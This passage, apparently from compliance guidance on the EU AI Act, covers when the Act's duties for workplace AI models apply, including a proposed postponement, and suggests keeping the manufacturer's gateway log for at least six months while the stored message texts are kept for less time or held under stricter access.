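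The Act, as passed in 2024, applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. An employer with such an assistant should check the amended text for the current date. Whichever date applies, six months is a sensible minimum for keeping the manufacturer's gateway log, provided that the stored message texts are kept for less time or have much stricter access controls.
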